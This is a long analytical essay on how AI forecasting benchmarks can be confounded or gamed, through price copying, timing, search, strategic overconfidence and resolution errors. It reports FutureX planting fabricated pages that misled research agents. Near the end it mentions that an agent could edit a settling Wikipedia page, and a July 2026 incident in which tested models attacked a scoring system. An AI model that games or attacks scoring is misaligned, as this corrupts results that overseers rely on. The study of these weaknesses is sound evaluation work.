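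Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, also reports that AI systems don't beat the market on rate decisions, "although they're no worse". Any later information that got past the controls would have improved the AI system's results, so leakage probably doesn't explain why it failed to beat the market.

Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, their forecast stayed at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes an earlier Financial Times article by Joel Suss, which found that superforecasters beat the futures market in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead in 2025.

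The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test can have included only about 14, which makes it hard to tell whether that confidence was justified. If the market price implies a 92% chance of a cut and the cut happens, a forecaster who gave it 100% beats the market's Brier score by 0.0064. If the cut doesn't happen, her score is 0.154 worse than the market's, which cancels 24 earlier successes. A forecaster who is slightly too confident could easily look better than the market for three years.

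Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers will follow the market even when it overreacts. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung sharply and superforecasters rightly held steady. But a forecaster can start from a price and move away from it, as the superforecasters on ForecastBench did with the prices they were given. The Financial Times test is evidence only that one system failed to improve on the market.

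### Hiding the price or subtracting it

The simplest remedy is to hide the price, as the Baseline leaderboard does, but only for models without tools. A system with web access can find the price itself, as the one in the Financial Times test did, and news articles often quote betting odds. Cutting off the web solves that problem but also removes the news, so the benchmark then measures how well a model forecasts from memory. Bastani and colleagues expected systems that look up markets unprompted to make the two leaderboards less distinct. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

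Another option is to show the price and score only how much each forecast improves on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score already does this for market questions, and it shows how little most entrants add to the market price. But the adjustment doesn't change how entrants rank on the same set of questions, so copying the price remains a good strategy whenever most others do worse than the market.

In the July 2024 round, for example, the market had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. The configuration that came closest, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, still trailed the market by 0.030. Of the top 15 configurations, 14 had been given the price. The same paper's measure of added information is closer to what a ranking should be based on, but it is too noisy to rank individual systems.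 When the researchers randomly split the questions in half and ranked the systems on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 when they used the Brier score.

Some benchmarks divide a model's score by the market's instead of subtracting one from the other. *TimeSeek* uses such a skill score, and the models it tested did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. The division alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the market is perfectly calibrated and a model is always ten percentage points off, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. The model then looks 4% worse than the market when the price is 50% and the market's expected score is 0.25, but 21% worse when the price is 5% and the market's expected score is 0.0475.

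Dominus proposes keeping the scoring unchanged and adding a line to the leaderboard that shows the score earned by copying the market price. This would take almost no work and would stop readers from mistaking successful copying for insight, but it wouldn't give entrants any new reason to make their own forecasts.

### Trading profit

A forecaster who only copies the market price makes no money, because a forecast equal to the price gives no reason to buy or sell. Trading profit therefore looks like a natural measure of what a forecaster adds. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how closely profit follows accuracy. The research came from the University of Chicago, New York University Shanghai and Kalshi's research arm, and Haifeng Xu of Prophet Arena is a co-author.

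Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, a market price *m*, a forecast *f* and an outcome *o*. Suppose the forecaster buys 2(*f* − *m*) contracts, or sells if that number is negative. If there are no trading costs, the profit is

profit = (*m* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)² + (*f* − *m*)²

The first two terms are the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, which is the edge. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the market, and it is never negative. A forecaster can therefore earn money while being less accurate than the price. Suppose the market price is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster predicts 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against 0.25, but the bonus is 0.16, so the expected profit is $0.08. The forecaster profits despite exaggerating because the bet was in the right direction.

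Accurate forecasters can also lose money if they bet badly. In one example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true probabilities of 5%, 10% and 85%. The market prices them at 10%, 89% and 1%, while a forecaster estimates 61%, 39% and 0%. The forecaster is closer to the truth overall, mainly because the market badly overrates the second outcome. But if she bets only on the outcome where she disagrees most with the market, she buys a contract on the first outcome for 10 cents when its expected value is 5 cents.

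Gu and colleagues prove that if the market is liquid enough, a more accurate forecaster can always expect a profit by sizing bets with a rule derived from the scoring method, and that essentially no other betting rule guarantees this. A benchmark could require every entrant to use this rule, but profit would then be little more than the edge in Brier score plus the bonus for disagreement. If entrants choose their own bets, the results will reflect both forecasting skill and trading skill.

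Trading costs weaken the link further. Yang and colleagues assume in their simulated trades that anyone can buy at exactly the market's implied probability. On a real exchange, buyers pay more than sellers receive, the exchange charges fees, and a large order moves the price against the person placing it. Gu and colleagues report that every system on an AI leaderboard that turns forecasts into trades lost money, although several were more accurate than the market. They also ran their own system on Kalshi with real money for a month and made a profit. This shows that the method can make money after real trading costs, but a month is too short to separate skill from luck.

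Profit also depends on who else is trading. One developer told Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, that the easy money on Kalshi is limited, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar systems were beginning to compete for it. An equally good system that arrived a year later would earn less, because the first would already have corrected the prices.

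## Late news, web search and the timing of forecasts

A market price usually becomes more accurate as its question nears the end. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), which presents a collection of prediction-market data, includes a test on 18 markets. The last traded price had an average Brier score of 0.203 early in a market's life, 0.170 at a middle stage and 0.114 in the final 24 hours. The sample is small, but improvement is expected because more news has come out and less time remains for anything to change. The same applies to other forecasters, so a system can improve its score just by answering later.

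### Decided but not yet resolved

A typical question goes through these stages:

question opens → forecast → event → result published → official resolution

The last three can be days or weeks apart. Metaculus reports that one question in its spring 2026 tournament was where March would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The answer was fixed by 1 April, but the official ranking had not yet been published. Anyone forecasting before it came out could have added up daily temperature estimates instead of predicting the weather.

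Organisers also need time to resolve questions. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) asked how the best AI entrant in that summer's Metaculus Cup would compare with the top five participants. The question opened on 23 June and closed on 23 August. Metaculus had scheduled the resolution for 1 September but did not announce it until 16 September.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists ForecastBench's protection against leaks as "Unresolved at submission". A question can meet that condition after newspapers have printed the answer, so "unresolved" is a weaker guarantee than "undetermined".

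### One question at three moments

Another question in the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla usually publishes the figure within a few days of the quarter's end. Suppose a yes-or-no version asks whether deliveries will exceed 350,000. Tesla publishes at 9 a.m. on 2 April, and the question stays open until midnight. A well-calibrated forecaster might answer as follows:

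| Time of forecast | State of the figure | Forecast | Brier score if yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Not yet determined | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2 April, 8 a.m. | Fixed but secret | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 April, 10 a.m. | Public | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

On 23 March, the forecaster has to judge how many cars Tesla can hand over in the remaining days. An hour before publication, the quarter is over, and it helps most to find registration figures and analysts' estimates and to combine them well. After publication, the forecaster only has to look up the number. (The remaining 1% allows for having misread the question.)

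A system's average score could be expected to improve by about 0.023 if it answered one question in ten after publication and the rest ten days before. That is more than the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market on ForecastBench.

Organisers can prevent this by closing such questions before the release. That works for scheduled announcements, but a minister may resign at any hour, and the organisers may not notice at once. Metaculus's published standard prompt for its own bots states that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". If the event happens while the question is open, that statement becomes false, and a model that relies on it over the news will forecast less accurately.

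### Early and late questions in one average

Xu and colleagues warn that pooling early and late market questions can confuse the choice of sampling times with forecasting ability. They cite *TimeSeek*, which tested ten models on the same 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. The models could search the web but did not see the price. Here are two of them on a skill score that equals 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's, so that a positive number beats the market:

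| Share of market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 |
| All five points | −0.068 | −0.252 |

Claude did better than GPT-5.2 at all five points. But if one benchmark had tested GPT-5.2 at the start of each market and another had tested Claude halfway through, GPT-5.2 would have appeared to beat the market and Claude would have appeared to lose to it. Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, and none did just before it closed.

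Part of the steep fall at the end comes from dividing by the market's score, which magnifies any deficit once the market is nearly certain. Dividing can't turn a lead into a deficit, though, so Claude did go from ahead of the market to behind it in this sample. *TimeSeek* gives no margins of error, and its markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, so "halfway" could mean one day before the end or more than five months before it.

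The researchers also ran each model without search, and the comparison suggests that search matters much more for late questions. Search changed the skill score by −0.08 to +0.21 just after the market opened, and raised every model's score by 0.73 to 1.71 just before the market closed. The division enlarges these late gains too, and some may come from leaks, because the researchers ran the test on past markets with a date filter.

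### Giving everyone the same moment

The simplest control is a common submission deadline. FutureX starts all its agents on the same daily schedule and allows each up to 30 minutes per question. An agent that misses a day can't catch up, because by the next day the web contains more information. Missed days therefore leave entrants with slightly different sets of questions. *FutureX* reports a simulation in which randomly dropping up to 20% of predictions added little noise. However, some real gaps occur because a model refuses to predict certain events, and those are unlikely to be random.

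A common deadline gives entrants access to similar news only if they must all forecast within a short period. In Metaculus's 2024 bot contest, questions stayed open for 24 hours and Metaculus scored the forecast in place at the close. A bot that ran in the last few minutes could have read nearly a day's more news than one that ran at the start. By the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus was launching bot questions one at a time and keeping each open for about two hours, so a bot could gain much less by starting late.

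A spot score on Metaculus counts only the forecast standing at a set time. That time is normally when the site reveals the crowd's forecast, which also limits copying. For the 2025 question about the Metaculus Cup, it was 28 June, 80 days before the resolution, so forecasters could not use news from July and August to improve their spot scores.

Metaculus bases the Cup's own forecasting prize on time-averaged scores, in which a forecast counts for as long as it stands. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves yes. The example uses the Baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. Someone who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth gets 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, an average of 27. Time-averaging rewards people for forecasting early and updating quickly, neither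 of which affects a spot score.

Averaging scores over time needs a safeguard if a question can resolve early. Suppose a question runs for two years, and the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and no chance of happening later. If organisers averaged only over the time before resolution, the first year's forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened but only half of it otherwise. Forecasters would then expect to score best by giving 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, instead of the true 20%. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as 0 and keeping it in the average, so the first year counts for half in either case.

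Even with a deadline or a spot score, questions are not comparable, because one may resolve tomorrow and another next year. Comparing entrants who answered different questions still requires an adjustment for difficulty.

### Giving everyone the same sources

Prophet Arena controls both what evidence models see and when they forecast. For each forecast, a search agent collects the titles, excerpts, dates and web addresses of recent reports, and every model receives the same packet along with current market prices. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o for the search in their 2025 study. Each new forecast comes halfway between the last one and the close of the event, down to a minimum gap. If the first comes 16 days before the close, the next come eight, four, two and one days before it, and so on.

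Yang and colleagues sorted the forecasts by the time left before resolution and found that several leading models were more accurate than the market at long range. Both the models and the market improved as resolution approached, but the market improved faster and was the most accurate in the final hours. This pattern may not be visible in an overall average. GPT-5's average Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

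Yang and colleagues conclude that markets absorb breaking news faster than models do. Some markets stay open during the event, so traders can follow a match live while a model reads a packet from earlier in the day. But slow absorption may not be the whole explanation, because the packet includes the market price. A model could have matched the market as it stood when the searcher made the packet by repeating that price.

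The models tended to be more cautious than the market. On questions that resolved yes, most gave lower probabilities than the market did, and Llama 4 Scout rarely went close to 100% even when the market had. If the market gives an event a 97% chance, a model gives it 85% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.0009 and the model's is 0.0225. Such caution hurts a model's score most near the end, when the market is often almost certain and usually right.

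Yang and colleagues left all forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results because these depend on live information rather than reasoning. This is sensible for comparing models with each other, but less neutral for comparing them with the market, because it removes the hours in which the market did best.

With a shared packet, however, a model can't follow up a lead, and if the searcher misses the decisive report, every model misses it too. The ranking then shows which model makes the best use of GPT-4o's research. Prophet Arena's design allows other search agents, so its organisers could repeat a round with a different one and see whether the ranking changes.

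### Open search and fabricated pages

FutureX lets agents do their own research, so its scores combine search with judgement. To test search separately, *FutureX* asked agents for the outcomes of 30 of the easier questions a week after the events had resolved. Grok-4 did best. Tencent's Hunyuan found past outcomes well but did much worse at predicting the same events beforehand, which *FutureX* attributes to weaker reasoning. Thirty questions provide only weak evidence for that, but the method is a simple way to find out why an agent scores badly.

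In another small test, the researchers asked agents for the current score of an esports match ten minutes after a game had ended, when major websites already had the result. Across five cases, OpenAI's research agent was the best at finding it and Alibaba's Qwen3 agent consistently failed. If a benchmark kept questions open after the result was public, this difference alone could rank one system above another.

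Open search also exposes agents to false information. FutureX tested this by publishing made-up pages that supported unlikely outcomes in five cases, including a sports championship and an election, and asking four commercial research agents to predict the outcomes. The agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba accepted the false story in all five cases, even though they also consulted other sources. Google's agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not, and it refused to cite the pages.

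Xu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that live retrieval is vulnerable to fabricated pages, but it shows only that agents believed a page the user had recommended, not how often they would find such a page by themselves. New pages seldom appear in search results, so the researchers put the link in the question and called it breaking news. The experiment also dates from July 2025, and newer agents may be harder to fool.

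Limiting agents to a vetted collection of sources would reduce the danger, though Xu and colleagues point out that such a collection may be less up to date. Giving every model the same unvetted packet would equalize the risk without reducing it, because one false report would reach them all.

### Should search count as forecasting skill?

Metaculus lists information retrieval first among the abilities that forecasting tests, along with modelling the world and judging under uncertainty. On this view, finding an overlooked shipping record is part of forecasting. A company that buys forecasts gets both the system's search and its reasoning, so a test that supplies the source material would measure only part of what the company buys.

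The opposing view is that search obscures what researchers want to measure, and Prophet Arena's shared packet reflects this view. Christian Williams, a Metaculus employee, made a related point about human forecasters in a 2023 forum comment, which suggested a leaderboard that would score only the last forecast before the site reveals the crowd's view, because "it rewards judgement" and doesn't require people to follow the news constantly.

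GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of better research from that of better forecasting methods. Its developer says it runs several commercial news and research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Metaculus's best standard bot relied on one news service and finished outside the top ten. The two bots also differ in their models, prompts and methods of combining forecasts, and Metaculus declines to credit any one feature for the win.

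More information doesn't always lead to a better forecast, either. One Metaculus question was about how Metaculus's own bots would do in a forecasting cup. The professional forecasters looked up the bots' current positions, 277th and 299th, and gave the event a 0.7% chance. The competing bots didn't find those rankings, relied on the general progress of AI and gave it 81%. The event happened, so the professionals had a much worse Brier score (0.99) than the bots (0.04). That is a single case, but in *TimeSeek* search also made seven of the ten models worse on political questions. Yang and colleagues found instead that extra sources were especially useful in politics. Both samples were small, and the models in Yang and colleagues' study, Prophet Arena, read a ready-made packet instead of searching for themselves.

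There is a strong case for counting search as a skill while the outcome is undetermined, but none once the result is public. GreeneiBot2's screenshots are good research in the first situation, but would amount to looking up the answer in the second. Questions like the March temperature ranking fall in between, because a forecaster can use partial data to estimate an answer that is fixed but unpublished. Economists routinely do this and call it nowcasting. It is a useful skill, but a benchmark should report it separately from predictions of events whose outcomes are still undetermined.

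For undetermined outcomes, organisers could accommodate both views by running each model twice at the same moment, once with a shared packet and once with its own search tools, and publishing both scores. The shared-packet score would allow a fairer comparison of reasoning, and the difference between the two scores would show how much the model's own research had helped or hurt.

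## Strategic entries, disputed resolutions and influence over outcomes

Even if every entrant forecasts at the same moment from the same sources, the best forecaster may not finish first. Another entrant may win because a reckless bet succeeds by luck, because the organisers record an outcome wrongly, or because that entrant already knows what will happen.

### Betting everything on one event

Suppose a benchmark has 20 questions about American policy that all resolve yes if the Republicans win the next election and no if the Democrats win, and each party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 100% on every question gets a perfect 0 if the Republicans win and the worst possible score of 1 if they lose. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler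 still finishes ahead half the time.

Honest forecasters do even worse in a larger field. If nine of them face one gambler, the gambler has a 50% chance of winning outright. The other nine tie, so they split the remaining 50% equally, or about 6% each.

A small gamble can be enough. Moving a distance *d* away from 50% adds *d*² to the expected score, so someone who says 60% throughout can expect 0.26 instead of 0.25 and still beats the honest forecasters half the time. But if several people gamble, the boldest of those who guessed right wins, which pushes them all towards 0% or 100%.

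Real question sets depend on more than one event. Suppose the 20 questions depend on five independent coin-flip events, with four questions for each. Someone who guesses all five outcomes with full certainty beats the honest forecaster's score of 0.25 by getting at least four right, which happens 19% of the time. If ten people guess this way independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them beats the honest forecaster. The top of a long leaderboard can therefore fill with overconfident forecasters even if nobody planned it.

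The questions don't have to follow the shared event exactly, either. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every event has the same probability, either 25% or 75%, and nobody knows which. The correct forecast is 50%. One rival says 25% every time and another says 75%. Over many questions, one of these rivals will score about 0.19 and the other about 0.44 (lower is better), so the forecaster who correctly says 50% will score 0.25 and almost always come second.

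Paleka and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a system had to forecast in September 2024 whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. A careful forecaster estimates the chance under each possible president and averages the two, while a gambler assumes one candidate will win and answers every political question accordingly. The gambler may choose the less likely winner if that candidate's policies would be easier to predict.

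### Contestants who played to win

*Who Predicted 2022* (Alexander, 2023) describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. He thought other entrants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would move inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave these related outcomes higher probabilities than he would have in isolation, because "last place was no worse than second". He thought his forecasts would have been much worse than average if Russia had not invaded.

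Kupyn also looked for outcomes that few rivals would predict, since a correct forecast helps an entrant less in a contest if many others share it. How much his strategy contributed is unclear, because he also judged the main event better than most entrants. Zach Stein-Perlman, who placed eighth, was even more open, using his pseudonym to explain that he was being overconfident on purpose, although according to the entry form there was no advantage in giving anything but honest predictions.

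Developers can also make automated forecasts deliberately bold. The data science platform Kaggle runs an annual contest in which people submit statistical models of an American college basketball tournament. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. Developers could try the same on ForecastBench, where the organisers publish every team's forecasts a day after the deadline, so anyone can study how rivals tend to answer.

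Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much such tactics help. In one, a forecaster who knew the true range of possible results for each question competed against 30 others on five numeric questions. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when she answered honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer, and 17.3% when she distorted two.

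Another simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters, 25 of them equally skilled and ten with little skill. Of the skilled forecasters, ten answered honestly, ten exaggerated every answer a little, and five changed their answer nearest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on a single question reached the top five most often, and the honest skilled forecasters did so least often, behind even the unskilled group.

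Sempere and Lawsen found that the incentive to distort a single question was much weaker after about ten questions. That is reassuring for ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in a round. However, their simulated questions were independent, while the outcomes of hundreds of real questions can depend on a few shared events.

Nobody has shown that AI forecasters gamble by carrying one assumption through many questions. Paleka and colleagues called it unclear in 2025 whether they do, partly because models contradicted themselves too often to apply an assumption consistently. The models in Prophet Arena were more cautious than the market. But a developer can select a forecaster that gambles without meaning to. A developer who tests 20 versions of a system on one year's questions and keeps the best may have picked the version whose bias matched that year's election result. Paleka and colleagues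 call this a winner's curse, because the top performer's score then overstates its ability.

### More than one entry

If a team submits two entries, one assuming a Republican victory and the other a Democratic one, one of them will get a perfect score on the 20 questions. With five independent events, 32 entries cover every combination of outcomes.

Metaculus restricts multiple entries differently across its competitions. Its general competition rules void all entries from anyone who enters more than once, including under other names. Its 2024 bot contest allowed only one bot per person or team. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user and requires developers to share their code or a description of how the bot works.

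That rule still allows related entries. The bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut finished second and fifth in the spring 2026 tournament, with almost identical average scores of 18.25 and 18.26. Atlas finished higher because Metaculus ranks bots by total score, and Atlas answered about 290 questions while Chestnut answered 228. There is no sign that the two were hedging against each other, and two similar bots would be a poor hedge because they would tend to fail together.

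ForecastBench is more open. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds invite entries that use any method based on a language model. Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, but this correction can't show whether a team has entered many versions of one system in the hope that one would do well.

A rough calculation shows how much that could help. The 95% interval around the adjusted score of Cassi AI's May 2026 entry was about 0.035 wide. If a team entered ten equally good systems with that much uncertainty and independent luck, the best-scoring one would look about 0.014 better on average than it really was, or about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over the market. Versions of one system share most of their luck, so the real benefit would be smaller unless the team deliberately made their forecasts differ.

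Anonymous entries make this harder to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute hides them on the main leaderboard unless readers choose to show them, and in July 2026 one of them ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. If teams can claim an anonymous entry later, they can put their name to a success and leave the failures anonymous. Publishing the forecasts provides a partial check, because readers can spot two entries that take opposite sides of the same event. Readers can't tell whether the same team submitted both, but the organisers can, because teams need their permission to upload forecasts.

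A forecaster can also gain from extra accounts that forecast badly, because many platforms score her against others on the same question. Suppose her Brier score is 0.10 and her four rivals average 0.12, which puts her ahead by 0.02. If she creates six fake accounts that each score 0.50, the average of the others rises to about 0.35 and her lead grows to about 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen point out that real rivals who answered the same question benefit too, so the trick works only if she chooses questions that few of them answer.

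### Choosing questions and exploiting deadlines

A forecaster who can choose her questions can improve her average score by avoiding hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it would be worse than her average. Adjusting scores for question difficulty removes much of this incentive, and so does ranking forecasters by total score.

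Ranking forecasters by the sum of their relative scores also gives them an incentive to answer every question. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 80%. Their average Brier score is 0.34 whether or not the event happens. A third person who knows nothing about the question can enter the average of their forecasts, 50%, and score 0.25, which is 0.09 better. A system that copies the crowd's average on hundreds of questions can therefore climb the ranking.

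Forecasters can also exploit deadlines. Commenting on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company by January 2025, one forecaster wrote that he would get a lot of points if it did, but that the question might take years to resolve as "no", and by then he wouldn't care. If a leaderboard counts only resolved questions, a team that wants a good score this year has an incentive to forecast too high on questions that can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The resulting losses come later, perhaps after the team has replaced the system.

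Some platforms have rewarded exaggeration because they lacked Metaculus's safeguard for questions that resolve early. Good Judgment Open, the public site from which Good Judgment recruited superforecasters, was one of them in 2021. If an event had a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks and no chance during the rest of the year, a forecaster got the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to IARPA during the original tournament, but that other participants voted not to correct it. The company used a proper scoring rule on its internal platform.

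### What it costs to reward honesty

The Brier score stops rewarding honesty when organisers give a prize only to the leaders. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. She can raise that to 80% by reporting 91%, because she then wins whenever the event happens. They prove that every contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner sometimes fails to reward honesty.

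Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts buy better odds. With *n* entrants, each wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

In the election example with two entrants, the honest forecaster has a 37.5% chance of winning the prize if the gambler guesses right and 87.5% if the gambler guesses wrong. The average is 62.5%, compared with 50% in an ordinary contest. The method works even if all the questions depend on one event.

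However, it often gives the prize to the wrong person. With *n* entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster in a field of ten wins at most 20% of the time, even if everyone else is completely wrong. Another version holds a lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it picks the best forecaster almost every time, but the number needed can be very large. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) calculated that the original proof required on the order of a million questions for 100 entrants. They then showed that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of entrants, rather than its square.

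Even a million questions would guarantee only that the winner's accuracy was within 0.1 Brier points of the best entrant's. That guarantee is far too loose for ForecastBench, where the leading entries' scores differ by much less.

Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that needs fewer questions and tolerates slight dishonesty. An entrant's chance of winning is proportional to exp(−*η* × total Brier score), where *η* sets how strongly the scores affect the odds. If *η* is small, one question barely changes anyone's chances, so an entrant gains little by misreporting her belief. With independent questions, an *η* of 0.0125 is small enough that no entrant has a reason to report more than five percentage points away from her belief.

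But the same setting reduces the reward for skill. Over 500 questions, an entrant who beats her only rival by 0.05 Brier points per question, a huge margin, would win 58% of the time, compared with 52.5% under the simple lottery. Correlated questions weaken the guarantee further, and Frongillo and colleagues confirm in a later paper that if every outcome is tied to a single event, no rule can reliably find the best forecaster.

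A lottery also works only if the entrants want the prize. Sempere and Lawsen note that if a high rank brings enough prestige, people will still exaggerate their forecasts to get it, and they suggest keeping the winners anonymous. Anonymity would defeat the purpose of many AI entries, because a company can't advertise an anonymous win. Bastani and colleagues list public recognition among the reasons to enter ForecastBench.

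Paying every forecaster according to her score would avoid the contest. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers seldom do this because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to pay. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to guess right every time. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ, so that each big event, such as an election, is uncertain in only one of the periods. Testing over several periods probably suits a public leaderboard best, but it means waiting through several elections or crises before trusting the top of the ranking.

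### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Scores also depend on how the organisers record what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for a language model that used a search engine to resolve questions another model had generated. They also note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial decisions about real-money markets. Alexander complained in November 2026 that people on prediction markets constantly try to exploit the wording of resolution criteria, though he gave no figures. A benchmark that takes a question from a market and accepts the market's decision also copies any mistake in that decision.

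These problems can be quite ordinary. In the 2022 contest, a participant pointed out flaws in the resolutions after Alexander had sent out the prize emails, and the organisers reconsidered three. One question was whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire. She had said she would step down as leader of the House Democrats, but not that she would leave Congress. Another was whether a cabinet-level official would resign. Eric Lander, a science adviser, had resigned, but the organisers had overlooked that he held that rank.

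The corrections left first and second place unchanged but changed who came third, fourth and fifth. Alexander gave prizes under both versions, so seven people shared five places. Some entrants who had been very confident on the disputed questions moved by a few dozen places. If a forecaster gave 95% to an outcome that the organisers then reversed, the reversal would have added about 2.9 to her logarithmic score, compared with the winner's total of 25.7.

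Organisers can cancel doubtful questions instead. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, they cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, or about 9%. Cancelling a question prevents an arbitrary ruling from deciding the contest, but it lets organisers choose which questions count when they can already see which entrants would benefit. ForecastBench reduces the need to trust organisers by publishing the resolved forecasts, so outsiders can change a disputed answer and recompute the ranking.

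Errors also change the best way to forecast. Suppose organisers record the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is correct. An event with true probability *p* will then go down as a yes with probability

*q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With an error rate of 2%, *q* always lies between 2% and 98%. To score well, a forecaster should report *q* instead of *p*. The scoring rules still reward honest forecasts of the recorded answer, which can differ from the true one, although Paleka and colleagues describe the noise as making the rules improper.

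For an event that is 99.9% likely, *q* is about 97.9%. The choice between the two numbers hardly matters under the Brier score but matters a good deal under the logarithmic one:

| | Forecasts 99.9% | Forecasts 97.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0209 | 0.0205 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 0.146 | 0.102 |

The second forecaster improves the logarithmic score by 30% without knowing anything more about the event. A developer can get most of this gain by keeping a system's forecasts between 2% and 98%. That would be sensible in a contest, but it would mislead a customer who needs to know whether the chance of a nuclear accident is 2% or 0.01%.

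Real errors are rarely this even. An automatic resolver that overlooks events will resolve too many questions as "no", which rewards forecasters who lean toward "no". A forecaster built on the same language model as the resolver might also misread an ambiguous question the same way, and score well for agreeing with the resolver.

### Distorting the evidence

Some people have tried to move markets with false information. Sempere and Lawsen recount that in July 2017 an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and ended the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into it thought the pollster mainly wanted to fool the press, and only secondarily to profit from the market. Another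 fake pollster, CSP Polling, kept releasing polls after journalists exposed it.

These people changed what forecasters believed but not the election results. A fake poll could affect an AI benchmark in two ways. Research agents might believe it, as some believed made-up pages in the FutureX experiment. It could also move a market price that the organisers use to measure difficulty, which would distort that measure. Suppose a price falls from 78% to 63% on the day forecasts are due, and the event then happens. The question's measured difficulty rises from 0.048 to 0.137, so every entrant's adjusted score on it improves by 0.089. Manipulating a single price would still achieve very little, because the average gain over 250 market questions is less than 0.0004 and everyone in the round benefits equally.

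Altering the source that settles the question might be more effective. ForecastBench generates some of its questions from official statistics, which very few people can alter, but others from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Other editors usually undo vandalism, but an automatic resolver could read the page before they do. Checking the page on several days would be an easy defence. An AI agent with open web access could in principle make such an edit itself. In the July 2026 incident, models being tested on hacking, not forecasting, attacked a scoring system.

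### Knowing or causing the outcome

Some questions let one person decide the answer. Paleka and colleagues mention that Manifold, one of ForecastBench's sources, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" ForecastBench's preference for heavily traded questions probably keeps most of these out. More serious questions can have the same weakness. For example, a minister knows whether she plans to resign and can change her mind.

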